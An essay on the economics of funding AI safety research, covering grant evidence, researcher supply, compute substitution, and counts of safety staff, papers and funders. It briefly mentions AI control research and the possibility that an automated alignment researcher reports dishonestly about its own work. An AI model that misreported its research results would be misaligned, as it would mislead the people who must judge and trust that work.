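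Another possible explanation is that an award acts as a seal of approval for investors. Howell thinks this unlikely, and Santoleri et al. tested it directly in a grant scheme that covered many industries and places. Companies that received money improved, but those that received only a mark of quality did not. If the same is true of AI, a government could not get small companies to do much more safety research by certifying their proposals and leaving others to fund them.

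Awards may benefit companies that never receive them. Myers describes a study he and Lanahan did of Energy Department awards, which some US states top up by 25% to 100%. Winners in those states received more money for reasons unrelated to the quality of their technology. The study found large spillovers to other inventors, and that following citations gives a very misleading picture of where the spillovers go. Cohen et al. (2026) also report that these awards can stimulate complementary innovation by other firms.

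Results from other grant programs are less consistent. *The causal effects of R&D grants*, a set of slides, contrasts Howell's positive result with a study of Italian companies by Bronzini and Iachini, which used a similar cut-off design and found no average effect. Howell describes the Italian recipients as large firms, which fits her finding that awards matter most to small and young ones. Economists also disagree about whether federal energy research crowds out private research. Howell cites Nemet and Kammen, who found little evidence that it does, and Popp and Newell, who found that it does.

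### Defense contracts

Defense departments fund research and buy the resulting products, so a company that wins a contract may expect sales to follow. Acemoglu cites a 2021 study by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen as evidence that government encouragement of high-tech investment can bring major benefits. He adds that top-down research often produces large distortions, and his main example is the US Air Force.

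The Air Force holds SBIR competitions about every four months. Its conventional topics are narrow, such as a coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. After 2018 the Air Force also ran an open competition, in which companies could propose anything they thought it would need. Howell, Jason Rathje, John Van Reenen and Jun Wong compared winners and losers in both kinds of competition.

Winning an open competition made the military more likely to adopt a company's technology and increased patenting. It also raised the chance of later venture capital by 5.4 percentage points, according to a Cato Institute brief on the research (2022). This was 68% of the average among open applicants, which implies an average of about 8%. Winning a conventional competition had no measurable effect on patents or venture capital, but it made the company more likely to win another SBIR award, which tied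 the Air Force more closely to the same suppliers.

Part of the difference arose because the open competition attracted younger companies with less defense experience. But Howell and her co-authors found that open awards had larger effects than conventional ones even among companies that had applied to both kinds of competition. Conventional topics worked better when they were less specific, and other Air Force reforms that attracted similar companies but kept narrow topics did less well than the open program. The freedom to choose the problem therefore seems to have helped, apart from its effect on which companies applied.

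An open call could help alignment research because nobody knows which methods will work, and a government office is unlikely to guess them in advance. A funder that wants a specific defensive tool, such as a program that repairs flaws in hospital software, has a stronger reason to specify the problem. Even then, the Air Force's experience suggests that the funder should describe what the tool must achieve and let applicants choose the method.

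### Government money in AI research

Governments have funded AI research for decades, so some of the evidence comes from AI itself. *The direction of technical change in AI and the trajectory effects* (Iori, Martinelli and Mina, 2021) analyzes 114,670 US patents on AI from 1976 to 2019. Government agencies owned 929 of them, and 3,597 acknowledged government funding, together at most 4% of the total. The Department of Defense was by far the largest supporter.

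Iori and her co-authors used patent citations to measure each patent's influence on all the later inventions that built on it, directly or indirectly. By this measure, government patents had a strong effect on the path that AI took, and those that agencies filed themselves had the strongest. The effect was greatest in the early years and weakened as private incentives took over. Governments might have backed areas that were going to do well anyway, but the results held up when Iori and her co-authors used matching and other statistical methods to allow for this.

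This is encouraging for supporters of public funding, because a small share of the patents had a large influence while the field was young. Alignment research is at an earlier stage than AI as a whole, so a modest budget may influence its direction more now than it will later. However, the study measures influence on later patents, so it cannot show how much additional research the money produced. Patents also cover little alignment research, which researchers mostly publish in papers or keep inside their companies.

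Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, in *Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, looked at national AI policies in 42 countries. They compared inventors in countries that adopted a policy with those in countries that had not, before and after the change. They counted a patent as novel if its text had little in common with other AI patents of its time. After a policy began, inventors filed more novel patents, and novel patents made up a larger share of their work. But they filed fewer patents in total relative to inventors elsewhere, and other inventors cited their work less. Output began to recover about three years after the policy, especially for breakthrough patents.

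This pattern would complicate any early evaluation of a safety program. If public money moves people toward riskier ideas, a count of papers or tools after two years could show a loss just before the gains appear. The decline was relative, since output in the countries with policies still grew, but more slowly than in the others. Some countries with policies gave grants and fellowships, others built computing infrastructure or paid companies, and several European countries relied more on guidance and regulation. The result is therefore the average effect of a national AI strategy, not the effect of money alone. Liu and colleagues did not separate safety research from other AI research, and much of the work these policies encouraged was presumably capability research.

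### What crowding in means for a small funder

American companies spent roughly two dollars on medical research for every dollar from the NIH, so the NIH is large relative to the companies it influences. A government program for AI safety would probably be tiny compared with the total research spending of AI companies, and an elasticity can be badly misleading at that scale.

Suppose companies spend $20 million on research in some field, a government spends $10 million, and private spending responds to public spending with an elasticity of 0.44, the figure for NIH money and patents. Raising the public budget by $1 million, or 10%, would then raise private spending by about 4.3%, or $860,000. If companies spent $500 million instead, the same formula would predict that the extra $1 million draws in more than $21 million. That is hard to believe, and it follows only because the formula treats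 a 10% rise in a tiny public budget like a 10% rise in a large one. If each public dollar drew in 86 cents however much companies already spent, the extra $1 million would raise the $500 million by less than 0.2%.

A small funder should therefore consider crowding in separately for each additional dollar and each problem. Its money is small compared with AI companies' total spending, but it could be large compared with what they spend on a question that brings in no customers, such as how to detect deception in systems more capable than today's. Companies do little work there that a grant could displace. For the same reason, they may not add money of their own until the results become useful to them. Private money is more likely to follow grants for security and defensive tools, but those grants are also more likely to pay for work that companies had already planned.

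Public money also has effects that private spending totals don't capture. Howell's NBER review includes a study of declines in federal research funding at 22 universities. The affected researchers became nearly half as likely to found a high-tech company and published less, especially basic work and work in leading journals. They also became twice as likely to appear as inventors on patents. Howell and her co-authors trace part of this to private funders, who used contracts to claim the results for themselves. Alignment methods protect the public best if every AI company can use them, so a public funder has a reason to pay for open research even if no private money follows.

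The strongest doubts concern additionality, or whether awards lead to activity that would not have happened otherwise. Comparisons at a cut-off show that winners did better than losers, but not whether they gained at the losers' expense. If 19 of 100 energy companies that narrowly won an award went on to raise venture capital, and 10 of 100 that narrowly lost did, the award may have created nine new investments. It may also have created none, if investors would otherwise have backed 14 or 15 companies in each group and moved to the winners. The NIH study is less open to this objection because it counts all the private patents in a research area, which makes it the better guide to a whole field. Its elasticities of 0.31 to 0.59 are much less dramatic than the gains of individual award winners.

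Money can also go to people who do not need it. Howell concludes that SBIR awards seem to crowd out private investment among larger firms that win many of them. She found a similar problem with tax credits for individuals who invest in young companies. The credits raised the number of these investments by about 18% but did not appear to create high-tech companies or jobs, partly because investors claimed them for deals they would have made anyway. By the same reasoning, a grant to a wealthy AI company for its own safety team is less likely to add research than a grant to a new laboratory or a university group that could not otherwise pay for the work.

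New groups may also hire from the safety teams of AI companies, and the pay needed to draw scientists from other topics could absorb much of the budget. Some of the private work that follows a safety grant will not be safety work. In medicine, most of the additional patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. An alignment grant could produce a method that makes AI models both easier to control and more useful to customers, and companies might respond by putting more money into capability research.

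## The view that researchers are too scarce and specialized to redirect cheaply

A grant leads to research only if capable people are free to do it. Economists who think a shortage of such people is the main limit expect a larger budget to achieve little until more people train or switch fields.

### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

The most direct evidence comes from medicine. The NIH lets most applicants choose their own topics, but it also issues requests for applications on narrow subjects, such as brain tumors in children or treatments for opioid abuse. Each request sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million. Scientists can compete in the open program instead, so economists can infer from scientists' choices how much money it takes to attract them to a less familiar subject.

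*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these choices to estimate how far scientists will move for money. To measure the distance between a scientist's past papers and a request, Myers used the National Library of Medicine's algorithm for finding related articles. The algorithm gives two texts a high score when both often mention the same topics and those topics are rare in other texts. He then paired about 140,000 scientists with the requests they could have answered, which gave 20.2 million pairs. On average, a scientist had about one chance in 1,800 of applying to a given request.

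Simply comparing large and small requests would understate how strongly money attracts scientists, because those who see a large sum also expect more rivals and so a lower chance of winning. Myers therefore predicted each scientist's probability of applying, added up everyone else's probabilities to get the expected number of rivals, and re-estimated the effect of money with that number held constant. In one version, this raised the estimated effect by about 70%.

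Similarity still mattered much more than money. In the versions of the analysis that put both on a common scale, making a request one standard deviation closer to a scientist's past work raised the chance of an application three to six times as much as making the sum one standard deviation larger. (A standard deviation measures how widely values typically spread around their average.) The response was also concentrated among scientists whose past work was most similar to the request. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, puts the effect of being in the top 1% for similarity at roughly 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile.

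Myers estimates that persuading a scientist to shift the direction of her research by one standard deviation takes a fourfold rise in expected grant money. Expected grant money is the amount on offer multiplied by her chance of getting it. Myers illustrates the distance with a researcher who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Her next project could be a dengue vaccine in the same animals, a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, or a new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses, each about one standard deviation further from her last paper. The two vaccine projects would look nearly the same to an outsider. Myers's later lecture slides give an elasticity of direction with respect to expected funding of about 0.1. At that elasticity, doubling expected funding would change the direction of a scientist's work by only about 7%.

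The published abstract gives no dollar amounts, but the working paper's abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), equated the fourfold rise with an extra $1 million a year. In a 2019 article for a general audience, Myers wrote that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to change her research by 30%, more than the NIH awards under any of its common grant programs. These amounts reflect the cost of medical laboratories, where a single piece of equipment can cost more than $100,000, so the fourfold ratio is probably a better guide to other fields than the dollar amounts.

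Myers also estimated the cost of changing subject by comparing grant sizes. If scientists could switch for free, they would enter targeted competitions until these paid no better than the open program, so any lasting difference measures how much scientists need to be paid to switch. He found that first-year awards were about 9% larger in targeted competitions than in open ones, and about 22% larger when he compared awards to the same scientist. This method could overstate the cost of switching, because some of the premium may compensate scientists for working on subjects they dislike. NIH staff told him that they use targeted competitions to fill gaps where the agency has few grants.

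### Whether the extra cost is worth paying

A high price for redirecting scientists would matter less if they then did good work. Myers tested this by comparing winners and losers with equally good proposals, using the same kind of luck in NIH budgets as Azoulay and colleagues. Winners of targeted grants published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the request. Targeted grants produced at least as many papers as open grants, in journals of about the same standing.

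The working paper concluded that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were "quite similar". The published article is more favorable to redirection, concluding that more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants, which may more than offset the additional cost. This considerably weakens the case against redirection, at least for requests on the scale that the NIH used. A much larger program would have to attract scientists whose past work is further from the target topic, who would cost more and might be less productive.

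The evidence is less clear on how long the change lasts. In the 2019 article, Myers wrote that the effects on the amount and direction of research fade after four to five years, but his 2023 slides describe the redirection as persistent. If the redirection fades in AI, a funder would have to keep paying the premium to prevent people from drifting back, rather than paying once to build up alignment research.

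Evidence on newcomers' work is more discouraging. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill et al., 2025) compared the sources researchers drew on in new work with those they had used before, across millions of papers and patents. The further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact the new work had. The penalty appeared in nearly all fields and had grown over five decades. It also affected researchers who turned to COVID-19, even though the subject was urgent and attracted a lot of attention.

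The two studies can both be right. Myers observed people who chose to apply, most of whom already did work close to the request. Hill and co-authors observed moves of every distance from earlier work, including moves by people who had little choice. A funder should therefore expect good results from a few recruits from nearby fields and weaker results from a large, rapid expansion. Citation impact is also an imperfect measure, because a solid but rarely cited paper on an important safety problem could be worth more than a highly cited paper on something else.

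AI researchers might move more cheaply than medical scientists. Someone who trains language models can often study their safety with the same software and computers, without rebuilding a laboratory. Safety research is also a small part of AI research, so it could grow a good deal by hiring only the people whose work is closest to it. The cost of recruiting would rise as that group ran out. Experienced security engineers should be able to move easily into agent security, which protects AI systems that act on a user's behalf. Theoretical work on alignment has fewer closely related fields to recruit from.

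Myers says he knows of no grant meant simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratory. Funders nearly always expect new results, so scientists bear the cost of learning a new subject themselves. A program that paid a capability researcher for a year of retraining, without requiring papers, would address this cost.

High switching costs can help a neglected field by keeping researchers in it. Myers's slides discuss a 2011 model by Acemoglu in which scientists divide their time between a technology that sells today and another that may become valuable later. They neglect the later one because somebody else may have improved on their work by the time it pays. Society benefits from that work no matter who earns the reward, so scientists do less of it than would be best for society. Those who would find it hard to leave the neglected field keep some of the work going. The same specialization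 that keeps capability researchers out of alignment may keep alignment researchers from leaving when capability teams offer more money.

### How much of a larger budget goes to higher pay

Salaries make up most research spending. If the number of qualified people hardly changes when pay rises, much of any increase in public funding goes to higher pay for people already qualified. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, tested this with US survey data on scientific workers' wages and found that federal research spending raised them significantly, especially in defense-related occupations such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defense, did not get the raises, according to *rerouting the pork barrel*.

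Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30% to 50% too high, because they count higher pay as more research. An estimated gain of 100 units of research would then be a real gain of 67 to 77.

A simplified calculation shows how the split between pay and people depends on the supply of researchers. Suppose that a field spends its entire budget on salaries, that everyone earns the same, and that a 1% rise in pay increases the number of researchers by ε%. Economists call ε the elasticity of labor supply. The budget equals pay multiplied by the number of researchers, so:

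new researchers = old researchers × (new budget ÷ old budget)^(ε ÷ (1 + ε))

The table applies this to a doubled budget. The elasticities are illustrative.

| Elasticity of labor supply | Increase in researchers | Increase in pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 3 | 68% | 19% |

The energy companies that Howell studied did better than most of the cases in this table, with gains in payroll and staff that correspond to a labor supply elasticity of about 2. But one small company can hire from others without affecting pay across the industry. If a whole field tries to grow at once, employers bid for the same people, and the elasticity should be lower.

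The supply of researchers also becomes more elastic over time, because higher pay can persuade students to specialize in the subject, and they may start work three to six years later. Goolsbee's discount is therefore most relevant to short programs. Even in the short run, if safety teams pay less than capability teams, raises could keep researchers from leaving, a benefit that a count of new hires would not include.

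Higher pay also makes research more expensive for organizations that receive no funding. Goolsbee gives the example of electrical engineers, whose wages rise with government research spending. Computer manufacturers without federal funding then have to pay their engineers more. This crowding out is easy to overlook because it happens far from the funded project.

### Gains in one place and losses in another

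Many US states offer tax credits for research, but Bloom and colleagues warned that these may only draw research from other states. Using state data from 1981 to 2004, Wilson (2009), in *Beggar Thy Neighbor?*, estimated that research in a state has a long-run elasticity of about −2.5 with respect to its after-tax cost there and about +2.5 with respect to the cost in other states.

If one state lowers its cost of research by 1%, research there rises by about 2.5%. If the other states lower theirs by 1%, research in the first state falls by about 2.5%. If all states do this together, the two effects cancel out, and the abstract of Wilson's working paper describes the net national effect as near zero. In an evaluation of the first state alone, its tax credit would look like a great success, although nearly all the gain would have come from other states.

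Wilson's result seems to conflict with Bloom and colleagues' finding that tax relief raises research spending in the long run, with an elasticity of 1 or more. This may be partly because companies can move projects between states more easily than between countries, so a national credit shifts less research across borders. Wilson's two elasticities are also approximate, and a moderate difference between them would allow some national gain, so his result does not prove that tax relief is useless everywhere.

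AI groups that hire from one another resemble Wilson's states. Suppose a new institute recruits ten alignment researchers from the safety teams of AI companies. The companies replace six of them: three from their own capability teams, two recent graduates and one person from another safety group. The institute would report ten new researchers, but the total would rise by only five, because the companies' safety teams would have lost four people and the other safety group one. The gain in research would be even smaller at first, because the five newcomers would have to learn the subject.

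The institute's offers may also raise pay across the field, as in Goolsbee's example. A safety group with a fixed salary budget of $2 million can employ ten people at $200,000 each. If competition raises pay by 10%, it can afford only nine. To learn what its money has achieved, a funder should therefore count researchers across the whole field and find out where the new ones came from.

Hiring from another group can still be worthwhile. An alignment researcher who leaves a company might publish methods that her employer would have kept secret, or study problems that the company had no reason to fund. A count of researchers would miss this gain, which comes from better use of her time.

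### Whether computing power can replace researchers

Researchers can also achieve more with better equipment or more assistance. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham estimate that distributing the current academic science budget better would increase output as much as raising the total budget by roughly 40%. In AI research, the most important equipment is computing power, and AI systems increasingly provide assistance.

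Myers and Goolsbee studied periods when only people could do research. If AI models can do a large part of it, that could undermine the argument from scarcity, because a funder could buy more research by paying for computing power, which a field can acquire much faster than experienced researchers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in August 2026 on automated alignment researchers, AI systems that carry out alignment research themselves.

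How much computing power can compensate for a shortage of people depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two, usually written σ. A standard formula, with equal weight on people and computing power, is:

output = (½ × people^r + ½ × computing power^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is exactly 1, output equals the square root of the product of the number of people and computing power. The table starts with one unit of each, keeps the number of people fixed, and shows how output grows with computing power.

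| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the computing power | 100 times the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the output | 2.0 times the output |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times |

If σ is 0.5, output can at most double, because the fixed number of people becomes the bottleneck. If σ is above 1, there is no such limit.

Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers fall on both sides of 1. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu published an analysis of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model gave an elasticity above 1, meaning that computing power and researchers were substitutes. Their alternative model allowed for the growing size of the most advanced AI systems, which makes a realistic experiment more expensive every year. It gave an elasticity below 1,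 meaning that the two were complements and more of one was of little use without more of the other. The data are limited to four companies over eleven years, and the answer depends on which model is right.

Those estimates also come from a period when researchers used computing power mainly to run experiments. An AI system that plans a study and writes the code uses computing power to do a person's work, so the estimates may understate how easily computing power and researchers can now replace each other. But experiments still need computing power, so a thousand automated researchers sharing the amount available to ten people would spend most of their time waiting for results.

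AI systems can probably replace human researchers more easily in some kinds of safety research than in others. Tests can show whether a defensive tool has repaired a software flaw, so automated researchers can try thousands of solutions and keep those that pass. Much of alignment research has no such test. If an AI system concludes that a new training method makes models honest, a person has to judge whether the evidence supports that, and the system's own honesty may be in doubt. Automation could therefore make experienced alignment researchers more valuable, since people could trust only as many automated results as those researchers had time to assess.

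Capability research may also gain from automation first, because its results are often easy to score, for example by how quickly a model trains or how many problems it solves. AI companies already own the computing power and can expect to earn money from better models.

Suppose that capability research gets ten times its former computing power, safety research gets twice its own, and neither gets more people. If σ is 2, the formula suggests that capability output would rise to 4.3 times its old level and safety output to about 1.5 times, so the ratio of safety to capability output would fall to a third of its former level. If σ is 0.5, the ratio would fall only to about 73% of that level, because the shortage of people holds back capability research too. When computing power for safety research grows more slowly, easier substitution increases safety output but lowers it further relative to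 capability output.

A funder that wanted safety research to keep pace would have to increase its computing power about as fast as AI companies increase theirs, unless rules reserved a share for safety. The added computing power would ease the shortage of people, but the funder would be competing for it with those companies and their customers. If the extra demand raised the price, money could again buy less than expected.

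## How fast safety research is already growing and how much money it receives

A forecast of how much research a grant or a rule would add depends on how fast safety research is already growing and whether safety funders paid for most of that growth.

No statistical office appears to count safety researchers. Most figures come from people in the field who compiled lists of organizations, papers and grants. These figures cover alignment much better than security or defensive tools.

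### People

A 2022 count put the AI safety field at the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers, with about 300 in technical research and 100 in policy, governance and advocacy. A September 2025 update by the same researcher gives about 600 in technical research and 500 in other work. Technical staff therefore doubled in three years, or grew about 26% a year. A curve fitted to the whole period since 2010 gives 21% a year.

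Both rates have known faults. The fitted curve assumes that each organization has always had its present number of staff. Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in the 2025 list, so the curve also includes 30 for 2010, when it was founded. This assumption makes past growth look too slow. Comparing the two counts probably makes growth look too fast, because the 2025 list includes older groups that the 2022 list missed.

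The difference between these growth rates makes a program's effect hard to judge. From 600 people in 2025, the field would reach about 1,060 in 2028 if it grew 21% a year and 1,200 if it grew 26%. That gap of about 140 people is larger than the effect in the first section's example, where a budget 20% above its old path added 9.5% to the number of researchers, which here would be about 100 people.

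The 2025 figure is also probably too low. The researcher found organizations through web searches and an AI research tool, then made an informed guess at each one's headcount from its team pages and publications. The list omits several Chinese institutes and most people who study safety in ordinary university departments or commercial AI teams. It gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley 10 technical staff, but a member of the center put the number at about 18. One organization is listed twice, with 10 people and with 40, which raises the total. Another reader noticed that each update had raised the figures for past years and suggested that the present count might be 50% to 100% too low, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical researchers.

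A count that misses the same share of researchers every year still gives the right growth rate. But it overstates how much a program would expand the field. Adding 100 researchers to a field of 1,200 increases it by 8%, but the increase would appear to be 17% if the count had found only 600.

Capability research seems to have grown faster than safety research. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 in 2025, although many of them are not researchers. One rough estimate of growth in capability staff is 30% to 40% a year. If that is right, safety researchers became a smaller share of all AI researchers even though their number doubled.

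### Conference papers

The number of AI safety papers has grown much faster than the number of staff. Researchers used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 by three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It classified 2,328 of them as being about AI safety.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
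|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

From 2022 to 2025 the number of safety papers rose more than fifteenfold, while the number of technical staff at dedicated safety organizations only doubled. Those staff can hardly have become seven or eight times as productive, so most of the new papers must have come from researchers outside those organizations.

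The researchers also searched the affiliations and acknowledgments in the papers' full texts for known safety organizations, training programs and funders. They found such a connection in 5 of 9 safety papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 from 2026 whose text they could retrieve. The number of papers with a connection rose by 145 and the number without one by 800, so about 85% of the growth came from work with no visible link to the dedicated safety field.

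This is evidence that safety grants didn't cause most of the growth, but it doesn't show that they achieved little. The researchers estimate that their search missed about 10% of the links to organizations, which would change the result only slightly. Indirect influence is a larger gap, because a grant may have paid for a method, a data set or a student's training that researchers elsewhere then used without acknowledging the funder. In the NIH study, most of the extra patents were for diseases the money was not meant for, and the benefits of safety grants may have spread in a similar way. Many of the 804 unconnected papers also had funding from universities, companies or general science budgets.

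Commercial demand explains part of the rise. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, began as a safety topic. Companies then adopted it because it makes chatbots more useful. Preprints on this and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, although a 2026 database of the field's funding lists no separate grants for the topic.

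The language model may have misclassified some papers, because it saw only titles and abstracts and the line between safety and neighboring subjects such as truthfulness, explainability or fairness is blurry. In 2019 it labeled only 9 of 2,701 papers as safety research, so it wrongly included at most about 0.3% of the non-safety papers that year. At that rate, only about 40 of the 999 papers it labeled as safety research in 2026 would be false entries.

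But the error rate may have risen since then. Many papers about improving language models now mention alignment or safety, and authors have a reason to use words that reviewers like. If the model wrongly counted 2% of the other papers as safety research in 2026, about 220 of the 999 would not be safety papers. Safety's share would still have risen about twentyfold since 2019.

The conferences also leave out much of what dedicated safety groups produce, such as workshop papers, reports and blog posts. Only 9 of the 2,328 papers are about AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned, although a well-known research group specializes in it. A broader keyword search of preprints found 351 safety papers in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025, which is growth of about 82% a year. Over the same period, the number of safety papers at the conferences more than doubled each year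 on average. A forecast of research output would therefore need a much higher baseline than a forecast of staff.

### Security and defensive tools

Alignment accounts for most of the 2025 staff list. Only five of the listed organizations specialize in AI security, with 21 people between them, or about 3% of the technical staff. By contrast, about a third of the conference papers cover three topics close to security: robustness against hostile inputs, red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) and safeguards against misuse. The paper count did not include security researchers' own conferences.

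Private investors have put much more money into AI security than one would guess from the staff list. Four companies (Protect AI, HiddenLayer, Gray Swan and Lakera) raised about $218 million in the funding rounds recorded in the 2026 database, and the two that raised the most are not on the staff list. Investors expect these companies to sell protection to businesses, so rules and insurance may affect this funding more than grants do.

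There seems to be no count of the people, papers or money devoted to defensive AI tools. One difficulty is deciding which work to include, because the skills that let a model repair software flaws also help it exploit them. Sorting projects will stay hard until researchers learn whether developers can improve a model's defensive skills while barely improving its offensive ones. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests this question to applicants and offers up to $50,000 in computing credits per project.

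A broader definition of AI safety funding would include money that has little to do with AI. The foundation Coefficient Giving expects to give more than $100 million for biosecurity in 2026, according to its notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428*. Its priorities include clean air and protective equipment. Some of this work protects people from the misuse of AI, but counting all of it as AI safety would badly inflate the baseline. Prize competitions have also paid for some defensive software.

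### Money from foundations and governments

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. A mid-2026 bulletin on safety funders forecasts that Coefficient Giving's safety grants will more than double in 2026. The total is hard to determine because Coefficient Giving does not publish every grant, and Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants, relies on public sources.

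The first table lists how much four other funders gave or planned to give within a year. The sums include money for policy and training work as well as research.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | About $177 million by June |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Less than a third of the 2026 sum | Up to $100 million planned |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $30 million to $40 million | $20 million to $40 million planned |
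| Lightcone Commons | Did not yet exist | About $20 million planned for the first round |

Longview's figure for 2026 is the difference between the running totals on its website at the end of 2025 and in June 2026. The four sums for 2026 add up to between $317 million and $337 million, but this counts some money more than once because donors often give through one another. Longview's sum covers only half the year, and Coefficient's grants are not included, so a total of $500 million or more for 2026 is plausible. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that funding for the whole field is hundreds of millions of dollars a year and will soon exceed $1 billion a year.

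The second table lists single commitments, which recipients may spend over several years. Adding them to the yearly sums would count some of the money twice.

| Recipient | Sum | Date | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million, partly conditional | July 2026 | Coefficient Giving |
| Redwood Research | $36 million | In use in September 2026 | Coefficient Giving |
| FAR.AI | Over $30 million | Secured during 2025 | Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, Survival and Flourishing Fund and others |
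| Alignment Project | £27 million | Launched in July 2025, enlarged since | UK government and partners |

Coefficient has committed $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit that works on the alignment of AI systems far more capable than people. Coefficient's chief executive called the grant the foundation's biggest yet for technical AI safety, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Of the total, $108 million is base funding and $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and its need for computing power (NeuronFeed, *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research*).

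The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) started the Alignment Project with just over £15 million and added £12 million when it announced the first 60 awards. The total includes $7.5 million from OpenAI, whose *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the money as support for work outside the leading laboratories. The program has closed to applications, and AISI's *The Alignment Project* says a similar one in 2026 is unlikely, so a yearly baseline should not assume this money will recur.

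Governments became major funders around 2023. The 2026 database lists about $159 million for AISI and its predecessor task force, $74 million for the British research agency ARIA and $36.5 million for Canada's safety institute. Part of this money pays for institutes that also test companies' models, so less than the total goes to research.

### What companies spend

AI companies probably spend more on safety research than the staff list implies, but none of the large ones seems to publish a figure. The list has 40 safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Readers of the list found the numbers for Anthropic and DeepMind surprisingly low. At $1 million each, a figure chosen only for illustration, the 90 researchers listed would cost $90 million a year, not counting computing power. Google DeepMind's researchers are also authors on 107 of the conference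 papers on safety, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51.

Computing power may cost these companies more than salaries, but their promises to provide it are poor evidence of what they spend. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power over four years, but it disbanded the team in May 2024.

The answer also depends on which companies count as safety organizations. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, says its only product will be a safe superintelligence. It has reportedly raised $8 billion (Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*), about ten times the $764 million in individual safety grants since 2005 listed in the 2026 database. The company also intends to advance capabilities, and outsiders cannot tell how it divides the money between safety and capabilities.

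With so little known, a forecast should probably keep companies' spending separate from the baseline for grants.

### Why growth in money and growth in research do not give an elasticity

With figures for both money and papers, it is tempting to divide the growth of one by the growth of the other and call the result an elasticity. The available data give absurd answers. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety fell from $81.7 million in 2021 to about $28 million in 2024, while safety preprints rose from 351 to 2,191 a year. By the formula in the first section, the elasticity is the logarithm of the research ratio divided by the logarithm of the funding ratio:

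ln(2,191 ÷ 351) ÷ ln(28 ÷ 81.7) ≈ −1.7

Taken literally, this would mean that cutting the budget produces more research. A different choice of years and funders gives the opposite result. Individual grants in the 2026 database total an average of $121 million a year for 2022 and 2023 and $134 million a year from 2024 to mid-2026, a rise of 11%. The average number of preprints a year rose 4.6-fold between 2022–2023 and 2024–2025. The implied elasticity is about 15, which would mean that spending 10% more quadruples the number of preprints. Neither estimate measures how researchers respond to funding.

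One reason is that more research can lead to more funding, as well as the reverse. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had limited the foundation's spending, and that the foundation had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. A foundation in this position spends more when it receives more good proposals, so its spending would rise along with research even if its grants had no effect.

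Whether money or papers come first differs by topic. AI control received money before many papers on it appeared, with Open Philanthropy giving Redwood Research $9.4 million in 2021 and $10.7 million in 2022. Preprints on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, but the database lists only about $1 million in grants for it. Research on evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities, had organizations by 2022 but almost no grants listed under that heading until 2024. It then received about $97 million, mostly from new government institutes.

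Some of these gaps come from how funding is recorded, so a topic that seems to have grown without money may have had money that nobody labeled. Anthropic itself paid for much of the early work on interpretability, and donors often give general support to organizations that work on several topics. The database may list these grants as support for the whole field instead of for interpretability. The records are also less complete for earlier years.

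A third factor, the value of AI companies, can affect both funding and research. When it rises, founders and investors have more to give away, and more students and scientists become interested in AI. Stan (2026) observes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of the leading companies increasingly depends on their stock market value. A comparison over time would credit donations with growth that excitement about AI would have caused anyway. But the boom also raises salaries in capability research, which makes it harder for safety groups to hire, so the comparison could either overstate or understate the effect of donations.

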